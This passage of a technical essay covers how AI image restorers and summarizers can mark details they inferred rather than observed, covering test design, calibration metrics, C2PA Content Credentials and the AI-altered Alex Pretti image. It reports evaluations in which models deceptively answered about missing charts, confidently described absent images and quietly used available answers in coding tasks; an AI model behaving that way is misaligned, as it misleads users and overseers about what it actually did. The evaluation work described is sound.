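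The largest of the six did better in about a quarter of cases without special training. It gave the date in the document, added the date it had learned elsewhere, and flagged the document as apparently wrong, so a reader could tell where each date came from.

### What developers have trained in image models

Developers who train image systems to disclose what they inferred have mostly trained them to predict error. *Trustworthy Endoscopic Super-Resolution* (2026) adds a small network to an upscaler that is already trained. The developer runs the upscaler on a fresh set of images whose sharp versions are known and records the squared error at each pixel. The small network learns to predict that error from the upscaler's internal activity, so each new upscaled image comes with a map of where it is likely to be wrong.

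Unlike repeated sampling, this method can detect mistakes that the upscaler makes every time, if the training pairs contain similar mistakes. The predicted error depends heavily on those pairs. Suppose the upscaler always restores a block averaging 100 as flat grey. If 1 in 100 such blocks is really an edge made of 0s and 200s, the average squared error is 100, or about 10 grey levels. If 80 in 100 are edges, it is 8,000, or about 89 grey levels. A network trained on photographs of sky would therefore predict little error on a printed page, where such edges are common, and conformal calibration on more photographs of sky wouldn't fix that.

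Predicted error is also a form of confidence, so it can't replace a source label. Image developers could add such a label more easily than text developers, because they often make their blurred training images by degrading sharp ones. They know the formula used to degrade the images, so they can calculate which details survived and train a second output to mark the ones that didn't.

There seems to be no published restoration model trained with both outputs, or with a reward for leaving an unreadable detail blurred. Such a reward could use the exam's scoring rule with a threshold of 0.9. On a number plate, a correct sharp digit would score one point, a blurred digit zero, and a wrong sharp digit minus nine, so the model would draw a sharp digit only if it was more than 90 percent likely to be right. Scoring would require recognizing the characters, because changing an 8 to a B alters very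 few pixels. For faces, it would require a face recognition system, and any bias in that system would affect whose features the model learned to leave blurred.

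## Testing whether the marks are right

A system can put its marks in the right format and still put them on the wrong sentences. To find out, a developer needs outputs for which somebody already knows which parts the system inferred. The test plan has five steps:

1. Build cases with known answers.
2. Count how many marks are right and how many inferences have no mark.
3. Score the confidence figures separately.
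4. Repeat the scoring for each subgroup of content and people.
5. Repeat it on inputs unlike the ones used so far.

### Building cases with known answers

For images, the usual method is to degrade a sharp picture by a known formula, restore it and compare the result with the original. This finds errors, but a digit that was illegible in the degraded picture is still inferred even if the system guesses it correctly. A developer who scores marks against errors would wrongly count a mark on that digit as a false alarm.

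A better test case uses two sharp pictures, one of a 6 and one of an 8, that become identical when degraded. Whichever digit the system draws from the degraded picture is inferred and should be marked. A third picture, whose digit is still legible after degradation, serves as a control because a mark there would be wrong.

For text, the developer can delete a fact from the source and check whether the summary still states it without a mark. Suppose a version of the museum transcript names Luis as the person who offers to call the supplier. The developer removes the name from that line and runs the summarizer on both versions.

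| Summary | Transcript with the name | Transcript without it |
|---|---|---|
| "Luis will call the supplier", unmarked | Right | Missed inference |
| "Luis will call the supplier", marked as inferred | False alarm | Right |
| "Speaker unclear" | Lost information | Right |

The developer also has to remove every other passage that establishes the fact. If Mei later says "Luis, tell me what the supplier says", the name still follows from the source.

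Luis did make the offer, so a fact-checker would pass the unmarked sentence in both columns. Testing the marks therefore requires a checker that sees only the source. Giving the checker web access can change which summaries look best. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) normally checks each claim against the source and the web. When it used the source alone, human summaries of science news scored below those of all five models, reversing the order found with web access.

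Developers can also alter the summary and leave the source alone, which tests a separate checker but not the summarizer's own marks. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025) describes SummEdits, a benchmark built by changing names and relations in summaries and having people label the results as factual or not. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) has a model replace one sentence of an existing summary. Some replacements contain only information from the article and make a useful control, since a checker might otherwise learn to spot the replacements' writing style instead of their missing support.

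### HalluGen's planted details

People are poor at labelling invented detail in images by hand. *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two experts marked the hallucinated regions in 50 images, their agreement was only 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's solution is to plant the false details with software, so that their locations are known.

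HalluGen alters the small steps by which a diffusion model restores an image. It picks one to three small patches, 16 to 24 pixels wide, in parts of the image with varied content. Inside each patch, it adds a push in the wrong direction:

- To make a detail that contradicts the source, it moves the patch away from agreement with the source.
- To make a detail that fits the source, it keeps the agreement but moves the patch away from the true image. It does this both in the pixel values and in the features that a pretrained recognition network extracts.

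The model's tendency to produce realistic images keeps the result plausible, and HalluGen weakens the guidance in the last steps. It then compares each patch with the source and the true image, and tries again if the planted detail isn't the intended kind.

The team applied this to 1,450 brain scan slices, after shrinking and blurring them and changing their contrast to imitate a cheap low-field scanner. Each slice has an ordinary restoration, a version with details that contradict the source and a version with details that fit it, for 4,350 images in all. Two experts who tried to tell the planted versions from the ordinary restorations were right 50.5 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. But the overlap between the tissue in the patches and the true tissue had fallen from 0.86 to 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match.

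The dataset labels ordinary restorations as free of hallucination, although the software that made them can also invent detail. Every planted detail is false, so a detector trained on the dataset learns to find errors and may miss invented detail that happens to be correct. HalluGen also struggles to plant visible detail in smooth regions.

### Why image-quality scores miss small false details

Most image-quality scores average the error over the whole picture, which hides small mistakes such as a wrong digit on a sign. A false lesion of 20 by 20 pixels covers only 0.6 percent of a 256 by 256 slice. If every pixel in the lesion is wrong by 60 grey levels and the rest are perfect, the mean squared error is about 22. An image with no false lesion but an error of 5 levels everywhere has a mean squared error of 25. The image with the false lesion therefore gets the better peak signal-to-noise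 ratio (PSNR), 34.7 decibels compared with 34.2.

A second weakness of scores designed to match human perception is that sharper images get better scores. Kim and colleagues found that hallucinated images scored better than correct but slightly blurred ones on PSNR and two other common measures.

The team's alternative, SHAFE, compares the features of each patch with those of the true image and gives the worst patches much more weight. Suppose an image has 256 patches, each differing from the true image by 0.1, and the difference for one patch rises to 0.8. The plain average rises only from 0.100 to 0.103. With weights of the kind SHAFE uses, the score can rise to about 0.67.

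The table gives the chance that each measure ranks a random image with a false detail as worse than a random image without one. Guessing scores 0.50. The last column covers 300 real, human-labelled outputs from three upscalers.

| Measure | Planted, contradicts the source | Planted, fits the source | Real outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| LPIPS, a perceptual measure | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
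| SHAFE, best version on real outputs | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Like CHEM, all three measures need the true image, so they can't mark a new photograph.

### Taking the source away

The simplest known case has no source. If someone asks a model about an image without attaching one, every visual detail in the answer is inferred. The same is true of every facial feature a face restorer produces from a plain grey square.

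OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test that asked models about charts after removing the charts. OpenAI classified 87 percent of the answers from its earlier o3 model as deceptive, compared with 9 percent for gpt-5-thinking. With a broken browsing tool, the rates were 61 and 11 percent. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on requests with missing content and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do the task.

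Anthropic ran similar tests on its Claude models in 2026. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview, from April, scored 93.8 percent on prompts that refer to missing context, compared with 80.8 percent for the best earlier Claude model. On requests for an unavailable tool, Mythos Preview scored 84.8 percent, up from 61.8. In the June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic distinguishes errors about the world from errors about the model's own situation, such as responding to an attachment that nobody provided. The second kind is closer to the errors that marks should help readers catch.

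Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no separate section on missing context, but it reports that the model was less likely than earlier ones to hallucinate inputs in a broader automated audit. Anthropic's October summary of tests on Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026) includes a more direct test of disclosure. Anthropic gave the model programming tasks whose answers were already available to it, for example in a newer version of the same software, and measured how often it used one without telling the user. Sonnet 5.5 did this less often than Sonnet 5.

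Outside researchers have found much higher failure rates. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions in 20 categories, including medicine and science, with the images removed. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60 percent of the time on average. They supplied details such as number plates and expiry dates. When asked to diagnose non-existent medical images, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases far more often than it found the patient normal.

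*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation for why models describe missing images. Training data never contain a question whose image is missing, so nothing in training determines what the model should do, and it fills in the image that the question makes likely. People tend to photograph and ask about unusual things, which would explain the excess of disease in the images the model makes up.

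A high score on ordinary image questions doesn't show that a model used the images. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks and found that they kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy when the images were removed. The team also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat the leading image models, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10 percent on average.

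To check whether a model used an image, a developer should ask each question with and without it and compare the answers, as *Mirage Probes* (2026) does. Matching answers are only a hint that the model didn't use the image, because it could have used the image and reached the same answer it would have guessed. The prompt without the image should not mention that the image is missing. GPT-5.1 did worse when told to guess without an image, so such a warning can hide how much the model answers from the question alone.

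A missing-input test must also include ordinary inputs, because otherwise a model that always replies "I can't see an image" would get a perfect score. Even a model that reliably notices when a photograph is missing may still guess at the contents of a blurred corner in one it receives.

### Scoring 1,000 sentences

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 summary sentences produced from the known cases are inferred. The system marks 120 sentences, 80 of them correctly.

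| | Marked | Unmarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Observed | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Four figures describe the marks:

- Precision, the share of marks that are right, is 80/120, or 67 percent.
- Recall, the share of inferred sentences that have a mark, is 80/100, or 80 percent.
- The false-mark rate is 40/900, so 4.4 percent of observed sentences have a mark they shouldn't.
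- Among unmarked sentences, 20/880, or 2.3 percent, are still inferred.

Precision helps a reader decide whether to check a marked sentence, and the last figure helps a reader decide whether to trust an unmarked one. Accuracy is less useful, because this system labels 94 percent of sentences correctly and a system that never marks anything would still get 90 percent. OpenAI's results on a factual quiz show the same problem. Two of its small models had similar accuracy, at 22 and 24 percent, but the first gave wrong answers to 26 percent of the questions and the second to 75 percent, because the first declined to answer far more often.

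Precision also depends on how common inferences are. With the same recall and false-mark rate, precision would be 95 percent on a test set where half the sentences are inferred. If only 10 sentences in 1,000 are inferred, the system makes about 44 false marks for every 8 correct ones, a precision of 15 percent. Planted cases are good for measuring recall, but measuring precision requires a sample of ordinary work. In March 2026, OpenAI used prompts representative of real use to test GPT-5.4 Thinking for the deceptive behaviours from the GPT-5 card.

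Errors in the answer key also distort the results. If a labeller wrongly marks 18 of the unmarked observed sentences as inferred, which is just 2 percent of all observed sentences, the apparent recall drops from 80 to 68 percent. Automatic graders can easily be that inaccurate. When people checked the grader OpenAI used for factual errors, they agreed with it 75 percent of the time, though OpenAI judged that the grader was often right when they disagreed. A checker that lists problems in its own words may also count the same problem twice, so *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) merges different descriptions of the same unsupported detail.

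### Choosing a threshold

Most detectors give each sentence a probability p of being inferred, and the developer chooses how high p must be before a mark appears. If a missed inference costs M and a false alarm costs A, a mark is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × A

which means that p must exceed A/(A + M). With equal costs, the threshold is 50 percent. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, it falls to 1/11, or about 9 percent.

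The table compares three possible settings of the detector on the same 1,000 sentences. The middle row is the system above.

| Setting | Missed inferences | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, 70 marks | 40 | 10 | 50 | 410 |
| Middle, 120 marks | 20 | 40 | 60 | 240 |
| Loose, 245 marks | 5 | 150 | 155 | 200 |

The strict setting does the least harm overall when a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful, and the loose setting does the least when a miss is ten times as harmful. The strict setting might suit a museum newsletter, and the loose one a medical note. But only 39 percent of the marks are correct under the loose setting, and if readers start ignoring the marks, the calculation understates the harm of false alarms.

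### Scoring the confidence

The probabilities need a test of their own, because the marks depend only on which side of the threshold a sentence falls. Calibration error measures how far they are from what happens. The developer sorts the sentences into groups with similar stated probabilities, finds the gap in each group between the average probability and the actual share, and averages the gaps:

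calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |stated_b − actual_b|

Here n_b is the number of sentences in group b, and N is the total. If the system gives each of 50 sentences a 90 percent chance of being inferred and 40 of them were inferred, that group's gap is 10 percentage points.

A system can have no calibration error and still be useless, like the model that wrote "70 percent" beside every claim. Of the 1,000 sentences, 100 are inferred, so a system that gives every sentence a 10 percent chance of being inferred is perfectly calibrated. A system that gives its 120 marked sentences a 67 percent chance and the other 880 a 2.3 percent chance is just as well calibrated and far more useful. The Brier score, for which lower is better, does distinguish them, at 0.090 for the first system and 0.046 for the second.

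The words around a claim may also convey more confidence than the model has. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A calibration test that uses only numerical confidence estimates would miss this.

For images, systems often express confidence as an interval for each pixel. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value, so 90 percent intervals should have a coverage of about 90 percent. A system can easily achieve this without knowing anything about the picture. For example, it would have a coverage of exactly 90 percent if it gave nine pixels in ten the interval from 0 to 255, which always contains the true value, and gave the tenth an impossible value.

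On a number plate, an interval that runs from black to white is correct at every pixel but doesn't help anyone tell an 8 from a B. The developer should therefore report the average width of the intervals as well as their coverage, and measure both inside the lettering and faces.

### Checking subgroups

An overall recall of 80 percent can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 80 of the 100 inferred sentences add harmless background, such as the county a city is in, and 20 name who agreed to do something. The system might mark 72 of the background sentences and 8 of the sentences about agreements. Its recall is then 90 percent for the background, where a mark hardly matters, but 40 percent for the agreements, where a missed mark means nobody calls the supplier.

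Small groups also give uncertain results. If a system marks 8 of 20 inferred sentences, its true recall could plausibly be from about 19 to 64 percent. Estimating it to within 5 percentage points would take about 370 inferred sentences of that kind, so the developer has to decide which groups matter most before building the test cases.

Which groups to compare depends on the task. For restored faces, they include race, sex and age, and the developer should compare false marks as well as missed ones. For questions about images, it is important to group results by subject. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, providing the image raised accuracy by 1 percentage point in one subject and 77 in another.

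### Checking unfamiliar inputs

The last step is to test the marks on material from a different camera, hospital or kind of meeting. Kim and colleagues trained a detector on HalluGen's images that needs only the restored image and its source. On new images from the same dataset, it scored 0.91 for details that contradict the source and 0.77 for details that fit it, on the same scale as the image-quality measures. On the real outputs, it scored 0.73, which is well above guessing but much lower than a developer would expect from the 0.91 alone.

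The missing-image tests show how much results for text depend on the choice of inputs. OpenAI's rate for gpt-5-thinking was 9 percent, but in the test by Asadi and colleagues, GPT-5 described missing images more than 60 percent of the time. The two tests used different questions and definitions of failure, and perhaps different settings. OpenAI had also trained its model on missing images. When Asadi and colleagues made small changes to the prompt, adding instructions that are common in such tests, most of the models described missing images 90 to 100 percent of the time.

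Finding no marking errors on one set of inputs is therefore weak evidence that the marks will be right on others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Public test cases also become familiar to models over time as they enter training data. Asadi and colleagues found that just naming the benchmark in the prompt raised the models' accuracy when they were given no images. A developer can keep some cases private and replace them regularly. Deleted-fact cases are easy to replace, since a developer can make one by removing a fact from any new document.

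## Recording the mark so that it stays with the file

Developers need to tell the people who see an output which parts of it are inferred. An app can display this on its own screen, but photographs and documents soon leave the app that made them. The main format for attaching such information to a file is Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). In February, C2PA (2026) reported that more than 6,000 of its members and affiliates had live applications of the standard.

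### Binding a record to a file

A Content Credential is a block of data that usually sits inside the file it describes. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the technical specification, divides it into three parts:

- **Assertions** are statements about the file, such as which camera took a photograph or what an editing program did to it.
- **The claim** lists the assertions, with a hash of each one. A hash is a short code that software calculates from data, and any change to the data gives a different code.
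- **The claim signature** is a digital signature on the claim. Only the holder of a private key, such as a camera maker or a software company, can produce it.

One of the assertions contains a hash of the file, including its pixels but not the bytes that hold the record, since a record can't contain a hash of itself. C2PA calls this hash a hard binding. Software that checks the photograph recalculates the hashes of the file and the assertions. If someone has changed a pixel, the file no longer matches its hash. Changing an assertion from "AI" to "camera" means it no longer matches the claim, and altering the claim to fit would break the signature. The software also checks whether the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on a trusted list.

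These checks establish who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is accurate. C2PA (2025) explains that Content Credentials don't assess whether the information in them is "true". A record stating that an enhancer only removed some noise will pass every check even if the enhancer generated a face that wasn't in the original.

### The record for a sharpened photograph

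C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a white paper from July 2026, shows developers how to record the use of generative AI. If someone opens a blurred photograph in an AI program and sharpens it, the record can contain five main entries:

1. An "opened" action shows that the program started from an existing file. It points to an entry for the original, which can include a small preview and the original's own Content Credential.
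2. An "enhanced" action gives the time of the change and the name and version of the software.
3. A source type, attached to that action, shows that AI made the change.
4. An AI disclosure assertion, which version 2.4 of the specification introduced, describes the model. The type of model is required. Its name and the degree of human involvement are optional.
5. A "changes" field lists the regions that the action affected.

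The first entry helps people compare the two versions, although a thumbnail rarely shows enough to settle a doubtful detail. The original's record can also list an address where a full copy is available.

For the second entry, the developer has to choose between "enhanced" and "edited". Version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification reserves "enhanced" for non-editorial changes such as noise reduction and sharpening. Changes that alter the meaning or intent of the content should go under "edited". That includes a sharpened face that might now show someone else, even if the app's button is labelled "Enhance". Since the program can't check whether it has changed the person's identity, a cautious developer would record "edited" whenever generative restoration redraws an unclear face or lettering.

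The choice of source type is also unsettled. Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.79.4*, the documentation for an open-source Content Credentials toolkit, includes a value for sharpening that is missing from the white paper's section on generative AI. At least three values could end up on the same photograph.

| Source type | Definition | Does it fit an AI-sharpened photograph? |
|---|---|---|
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A model created the whole file without using existing media as a main input | No, but the white paper's "enhanced" example uses it |
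| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | A generative model augmented, corrected or enhanced the file | Yes, and the white paper uses it for removing a tree from a photograph |
| algorithmicallyEnhanced | An algorithm corrected the file without changing its main content, as in sharpening | Only if the software added no detail that matters |

An app that took the first value literally would describe a real photograph as wholly synthetic, while the third value would make an invented face look like routine processing. On a charitable reading, the value in the white paper's "enhanced" example describes what the action added, not the whole file. C2PA presents the examples as guidance rather than rules, but developers tend to copy them. The second value is the safest choice for generative restoration because its definition explicitly mentions enhancement.

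The record can also include the model's inputs and settings, such as the text prompt, any reference images, the random seed and the number of denoising steps. For a restored photograph, these may be more useful than the name of the model. A prompt such as "make the gun in his hand clearer" would show that the user had suggested the gun. Someone with the original photograph, the same model and the same settings could also rerun the restoration with different seeds to see which details change. C2PA warns that prompts can contain personal information, so an app needs the user's consent before it includes them.

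### Marking a region

In the white paper's simplest example of a region, AI has removed a tree from the background of a photograph. The "changes" field describes a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 high, with its top left corner 320 pixels from the left edge of the picture and 85 from the top. The record includes a short description saying that a tree used to be there. An app that reads the record can outline the rectangle.

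These coordinates mark the wrong area if the picture changes size. At half size, for example, the affected area starts at 160 and 42.5. The white paper recommends percentages for pictures that people may resize later. It also allows circles and polygons for areas that aren't rectangular.

Regions work similarly in other kinds of file. In the white paper's video example, AI replaces a speaker's face between 32.5 and 47.0 seconds, and the region combines that period with a rectangle around the face. For a song with an AI-replaced vocal phrase, the region runs from 68 to 72 seconds. In a PDF, it can be the third to fifth paragraphs of a section, or a rectangle on a page if the file doesn't record where its paragraphs are.

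The specification also lets a text region begin and end at particular characters, so a summarizer could mark only the word "Luis" in "Luis will call the supplier", the part that the museum transcript doesn't establish. But because the mark is stored in the file rather than in the sentence, it is lost when someone pastes the sentence into an email. An epigrapher's square brackets would be copied along with the words.

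### What the region list leaves unsettled

A record can be valid without listing any regions. The white paper recommends listing them where possible, but some editing tools don't work within clearly defined areas, and their developers may leave the field out. According to the toolkit's documentation, software should then treat anything as possibly changed. The list of actions may also be incomplete. A separate field can indicate that the list includes everything the program did. Without that indication, a reader may assume that the program did more.

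A generative upscaler recalculates every pixel, so an accurate mark has to cover the whole picture. In a photograph of a car beside a hedge, the mark would cover both the leaves and the number plate, so a viewer would learn only that AI had processed the file.

A developer could do better with an uncertainty map from repeated sampling or calibrated error bounds. The software would draw polygons around the areas where the possible restorations differ most and record them as regions. It would need to explain in the description that the source doesn't determine what belongs in these areas. The field that holds the regions normally lists what an action changed, so without the explanation a reader might conclude that the software had changed nothing else.

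Version 2.3 of C2PA has no standard field for how confident the software is in a region. A region can have a name, an identifier, a type, a description and some further metadata. The metadata can include a rating from 1 to 5, but that rates the quality of a statement in the record, such as whether the list of actions is complete, and isn't meant for the probability that a digit is an 8.

The format still allows a company to add such a number. Custom fields can hold a probability, and a record can contain an embedded file, so the software could store its uncertainty map as a greyscale image. The specification already has a standard assertion for depth maps, which give the distance to each point in a scene, so a standard assertion for uncertainty maps would not be a large departure.

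Until C2PA defines a standard for this mark, other companies' apps won't be able to interpret the custom data and will probably ignore it. A good standard would have separate fields for the chance that the source establishes a detail and the chance that the detail is correct. With only one field, some developers would use it for the first and some for the second.

### What happens when people share the file

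The hard binding is meant to break when anyone alters the file, but harmless changes break it too. If a website compresses a photograph with software that doesn't support Content Credentials, the record either disappears or no longer matches the file. In early guidance, C2PA advised against removing records entirely but acknowledged that many publishers, including *The New York Times*, stripped metadata from their images.

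Screenshots also lose the record, because a screenshot is a new file made from the pixels on the screen. Even a screenshot tool that supports the standard could sign a record that accurately lists the source type as "screen capture" but contains no information about how AI had altered the picture.

Little public data exists on how often platforms keep the record and show it. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video wasn't real, and viewers had to open the description to see it. One video can't establish a rate, and the platforms may have changed since. C2PA's figure of 6,000 members and affiliates doesn't measure how many files reach viewers with their records intact.

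Losses also compound as a picture moves between services. If each of five services keeps the record 80 percent of the time, only about 33 percent of pictures will still have it at the end. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that the picture never had one.

A hidden watermark offers a backup. The process has three steps:

1. The software adds an invisible pattern to the pixels that contains an identifier, and it stores a copy of the record in an online repository.
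2. Someone shares the picture, and a platform strips the record from the file.
3. A checking tool detects the pattern, looks up the identifier and retrieves the stored copy.

C2PA calls a record that people can recover in this way a Durable Content Credential. C2PA also allows people to look up a record by fingerprint, a code that software calculates from the content without adding anything to it. Fingerprints are particularly risky for restored photographs because they are designed to match near duplicates, and an enhanced photograph is often a near duplicate of its original. A search using a version in which AI had redrawn a hand could return the original's record, which would attribute the picture to a camera. A watermark that the enhancer adds to its own output avoids this mix-up.

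### When a valid signature misleads

A record can mislead even if it stays with the file through every copy. Someone can display an AI-altered picture on a good screen and photograph it with a camera that signs its photographs. The camera will correctly record that it took a photograph, but most viewers will assume that it photographed the scene itself. If the camera also stores a depth map, the map can reveal the trick by showing a flat surface where there should be a street. The C2PA specification provides a code for reporting this mismatch.

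Cameras can also sign pictures they didn't take. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer showed that the multiple-exposure mode could make it sign such a picture. Revocation helps only if the viewer's software checks for it, and the specification treats a skipped check as informational rather than as a failure.

### Google's Pixel phones

A camera maker can have the record attached when the photograph is taken. Starting with the Pixel 10 in 2025, Google's camera app has attached Content Credentials to every photograph, including those that use generative zoom. Because the phone signs every photograph, a missing record is at least a reason to ask what happened to the file. If it signed only AI-assisted photographs, one that had lost its record would look just like an ordinary photograph.

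The source types can distinguish the two zoom methods described earlier. "Computational capture" covers pictures made by merging several frames without generative AI, so it fits Super Zoom. Pro Zoom pictures need one of the values for generative AI.

That distinction is useful, but it applies to the whole photograph. A viewer who learns that AI helped with a photograph of a distant shop sign still doesn't know whether the lens resolved the third letter. Google could add this detail by having the phone record which regions contain unclear lettering when it makes the picture.

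### The enhanced image of Alex Pretti

On January 24, 2026, federal immigration officers in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse. The Department of Homeland Security said that Pretti had approached the officers with a handgun. Videos from several angles show Pretti holding a phone before the officers tackled him, and authenticated footage shows an officer taking a gun from Pretti's belt holster.

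The AI-enhanced picture discussed earlier, which people shared thousands of times, was made from a video frame with blurred details that shows Pretti falling beside an officer with a drawn handgun. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) compared the picture with the frame and found that the general shapes matched. But in the enhanced picture, a kneeling officer was missing his head and hands, a leg had merged with a gun on the ground, and the sole of a boot looked like a jagged rock.

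The software also changed the object in Pretti's hand. Briceño (2026), in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, writes that the altered object resembles a handgun, and some users took the picture as proof that Pretti had been armed. The retired general Raymond Thomas posted the picture on X without a caption, in response to statements by administration officials. The former Sky News presenter Kay Burley also shared it, calling it a "deeply troubling image".

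Senator Dick Durbin then displayed the picture in the US Senate during a speech condemning the killing of citizens by immigration officers, and posted a video of the speech on January 29. AFP's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026) reports that Durbin's office acknowledged the mistake the next day. The office said the picture had circulated widely and staff hadn't realized that someone had "slightly edited" it. People who blamed Pretti and people who blamed the officers had both treated the picture as a record of the event.

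The picture did contain a mark, a watermark called SynthID that Google adds to images its AI creates or edits. Google's Gemini found it when Briceño's organisation, PolitiFact, uploaded the picture on January 26. The watermark had survived at least some of the sharing, but it was invisible to viewers. PolitiFact published its finding on January 27, two days before Durbin posted the speech.

None of these reports mentions a Content Credential. If the enhanced file had one, a screenshot or an upload could have removed it, and even if it had survived, people who saw the picture in a feed would have had to look for it. A complete record would have shown that AI had edited the whole frame, without singling out the hand. A credential on the bystander's original video would have helped to authenticate it, but couldn't have stopped anyone from copying a frame.

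Social platforms could have scanned the picture for SynthID and shown a notice. The notice would have reached far more people than a fact-check, if the platforms had access to Google's detector and those of other AI companies. But it would have appeared only on the platform's page, so a staff member who downloaded the picture for a speech would have received a copy without the notice.

If Durbin's staff had checked the picture, they would have kept it out of the Senate. They could have uploaded it to Gemini, as PolitiFact did, or compared it with the video, which would also have shown them what was wrong. The missing head was visible without any tools. But by the time the picture reached the Senate, the false claim about the gun had been spreading for days.

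Only the enhancer could have intervened before the picture was first posted. It could have left the hand blurred, since the frame didn't show what was in it, or put a visible mark across the hand in the picture itself. The user might have cropped out the mark or switched to a tool that did neither. But a blurred hand would have stayed blurred in every screenshot, and viewers would not have seen a sharp image of a gun.

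## Showing the mark so that readers use it

A visible mark is useful only if it changes what readers do. Readers who learn that software supplied a name or a face should check it, or at least not act on it without other evidence. The mark's format affects how easily they can do that.

| Format | What the reader has to do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| General notice, such as "AI-enhanced" | Work out which parts the software supplied | The reader ignores it or doubts everything equally |
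| Shading or an outline on the inferred part | Check that part | The reader trusts the rest too much, or copies the text and loses the shading |
| Several alternative outputs | Notice where they differ | The reader picks a favourite, though all may be wrong |
| The source beside the result | Compare the two | The reader has no time, or sees a copy that leaves out the source |
| A worded hedge, such as "probably" | Judge how much doubt the word expresses | Different people read the word differently |
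| A number, such as "70%" | Decide whether 70 percent is good enough | The number is wrong, or the reader doesn't know what it measures |
| A gap left blank | Look elsewhere or do without | The reader fills the gap with a guess, or concludes that nothing was there |

### Apple's notification summaries

Apple's iPhone software can condense several notifications from one app into a single sentence. In December 2024 it turned a BBC headline into "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. Willison (2024) notes a similar error that turned a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu into "Netanyahu arrested". The alerts appeared to come from the news organisations' own apps.

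After the BBC complained about Apple's AI summaries of news alerts, Apple promised in January to make the role of AI clearer, but critics considered this inadequate, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Apple then suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps and italicized those for other apps. heise online's *iOS 18.3* objected that readers can't tell from italics alone that a summary may contain errors.

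Apple brought back notification summaries for news apps in July 2025, in a test version of iOS 26 (MacRumors, *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps*, 2025). Users could choose whether to turn them on, and those who did saw a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." (9to5Mac, *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*). Each news summary also had a permanent line reading "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". Summaries of other apps' notifications were still marked only by italics (9to5Mac, *Here's what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*).

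The new line is better than italics because nobody has to learn what it means, and it makes clear that the BBC didn't write the sentence. But neither style shows which words the software inferred. In "Netanyahu arrested", only the name came from the headline, yet both words would be in the same italics under the same line. Readers who follow the advice to verify have to open the article, which uses up the time the summary was meant to save. The red warning appears during set-up, so few people will remember it when they read a headline months later.

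Smaller inferences are even harder to spot. Suppose the message "The doctor rang the nurse because she was running late" is summarized as "Nurse running late", though it's unclear from the message who was late. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested Apple's model on 70,000 ambiguous scenarios involving people's jobs, and 77 percent of the summaries tied the pronoun to one profession. In another 900 ambiguous scenarios, the model invented an association 15 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for a Google model a third of its size. AppleInsider notes that the researchers used developer tools and deliberately ambiguous texts, so ordinary notifications probably contain fewer of these errors.

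### What AI labels do to belief

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested general labels on 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Each person judged 24 social media posts, half with true claims and half with false ones. Half of each kind had AI-generated images, and the rest had ordinary photographs. One group saw no labels, and a second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image. For a third group, one in three posts was mislabeled, either an AI image without the label or a photograph with it.

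The labels helped people reject slightly more of the false claims that had AI images (84.9 percent, compared with 82.1 percent without labels). But they also made people less likely to believe true claims with AI images, by roughly 5 percentage points, and more likely to believe false claims with ordinary photographs, by roughly 3 points, according to the study's statistical model.

Overall, people became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The study measures this ability as

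d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

Here H is the share of true claims that people believe, FA is the share of false claims they believe, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who believes 50 percent of true claims and 32 percent of false ones scores 0.47, the average without labels. The average with labels was 0.41, the score of someone who still believes 50 percent of true claims but 34 percent of false ones.

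The researchers had told participants that the labels described how the images were made, but participants still treated them as judgments of whether the claims were true. Readers may misread a mark for inferred content in the same way. If a summary shades "West Yorkshire" because the transcript doesn't mention it, some readers will probably conclude that Leeds isn't in West Yorkshire. A mark should therefore include wording that explains it, such as "not in the recording".

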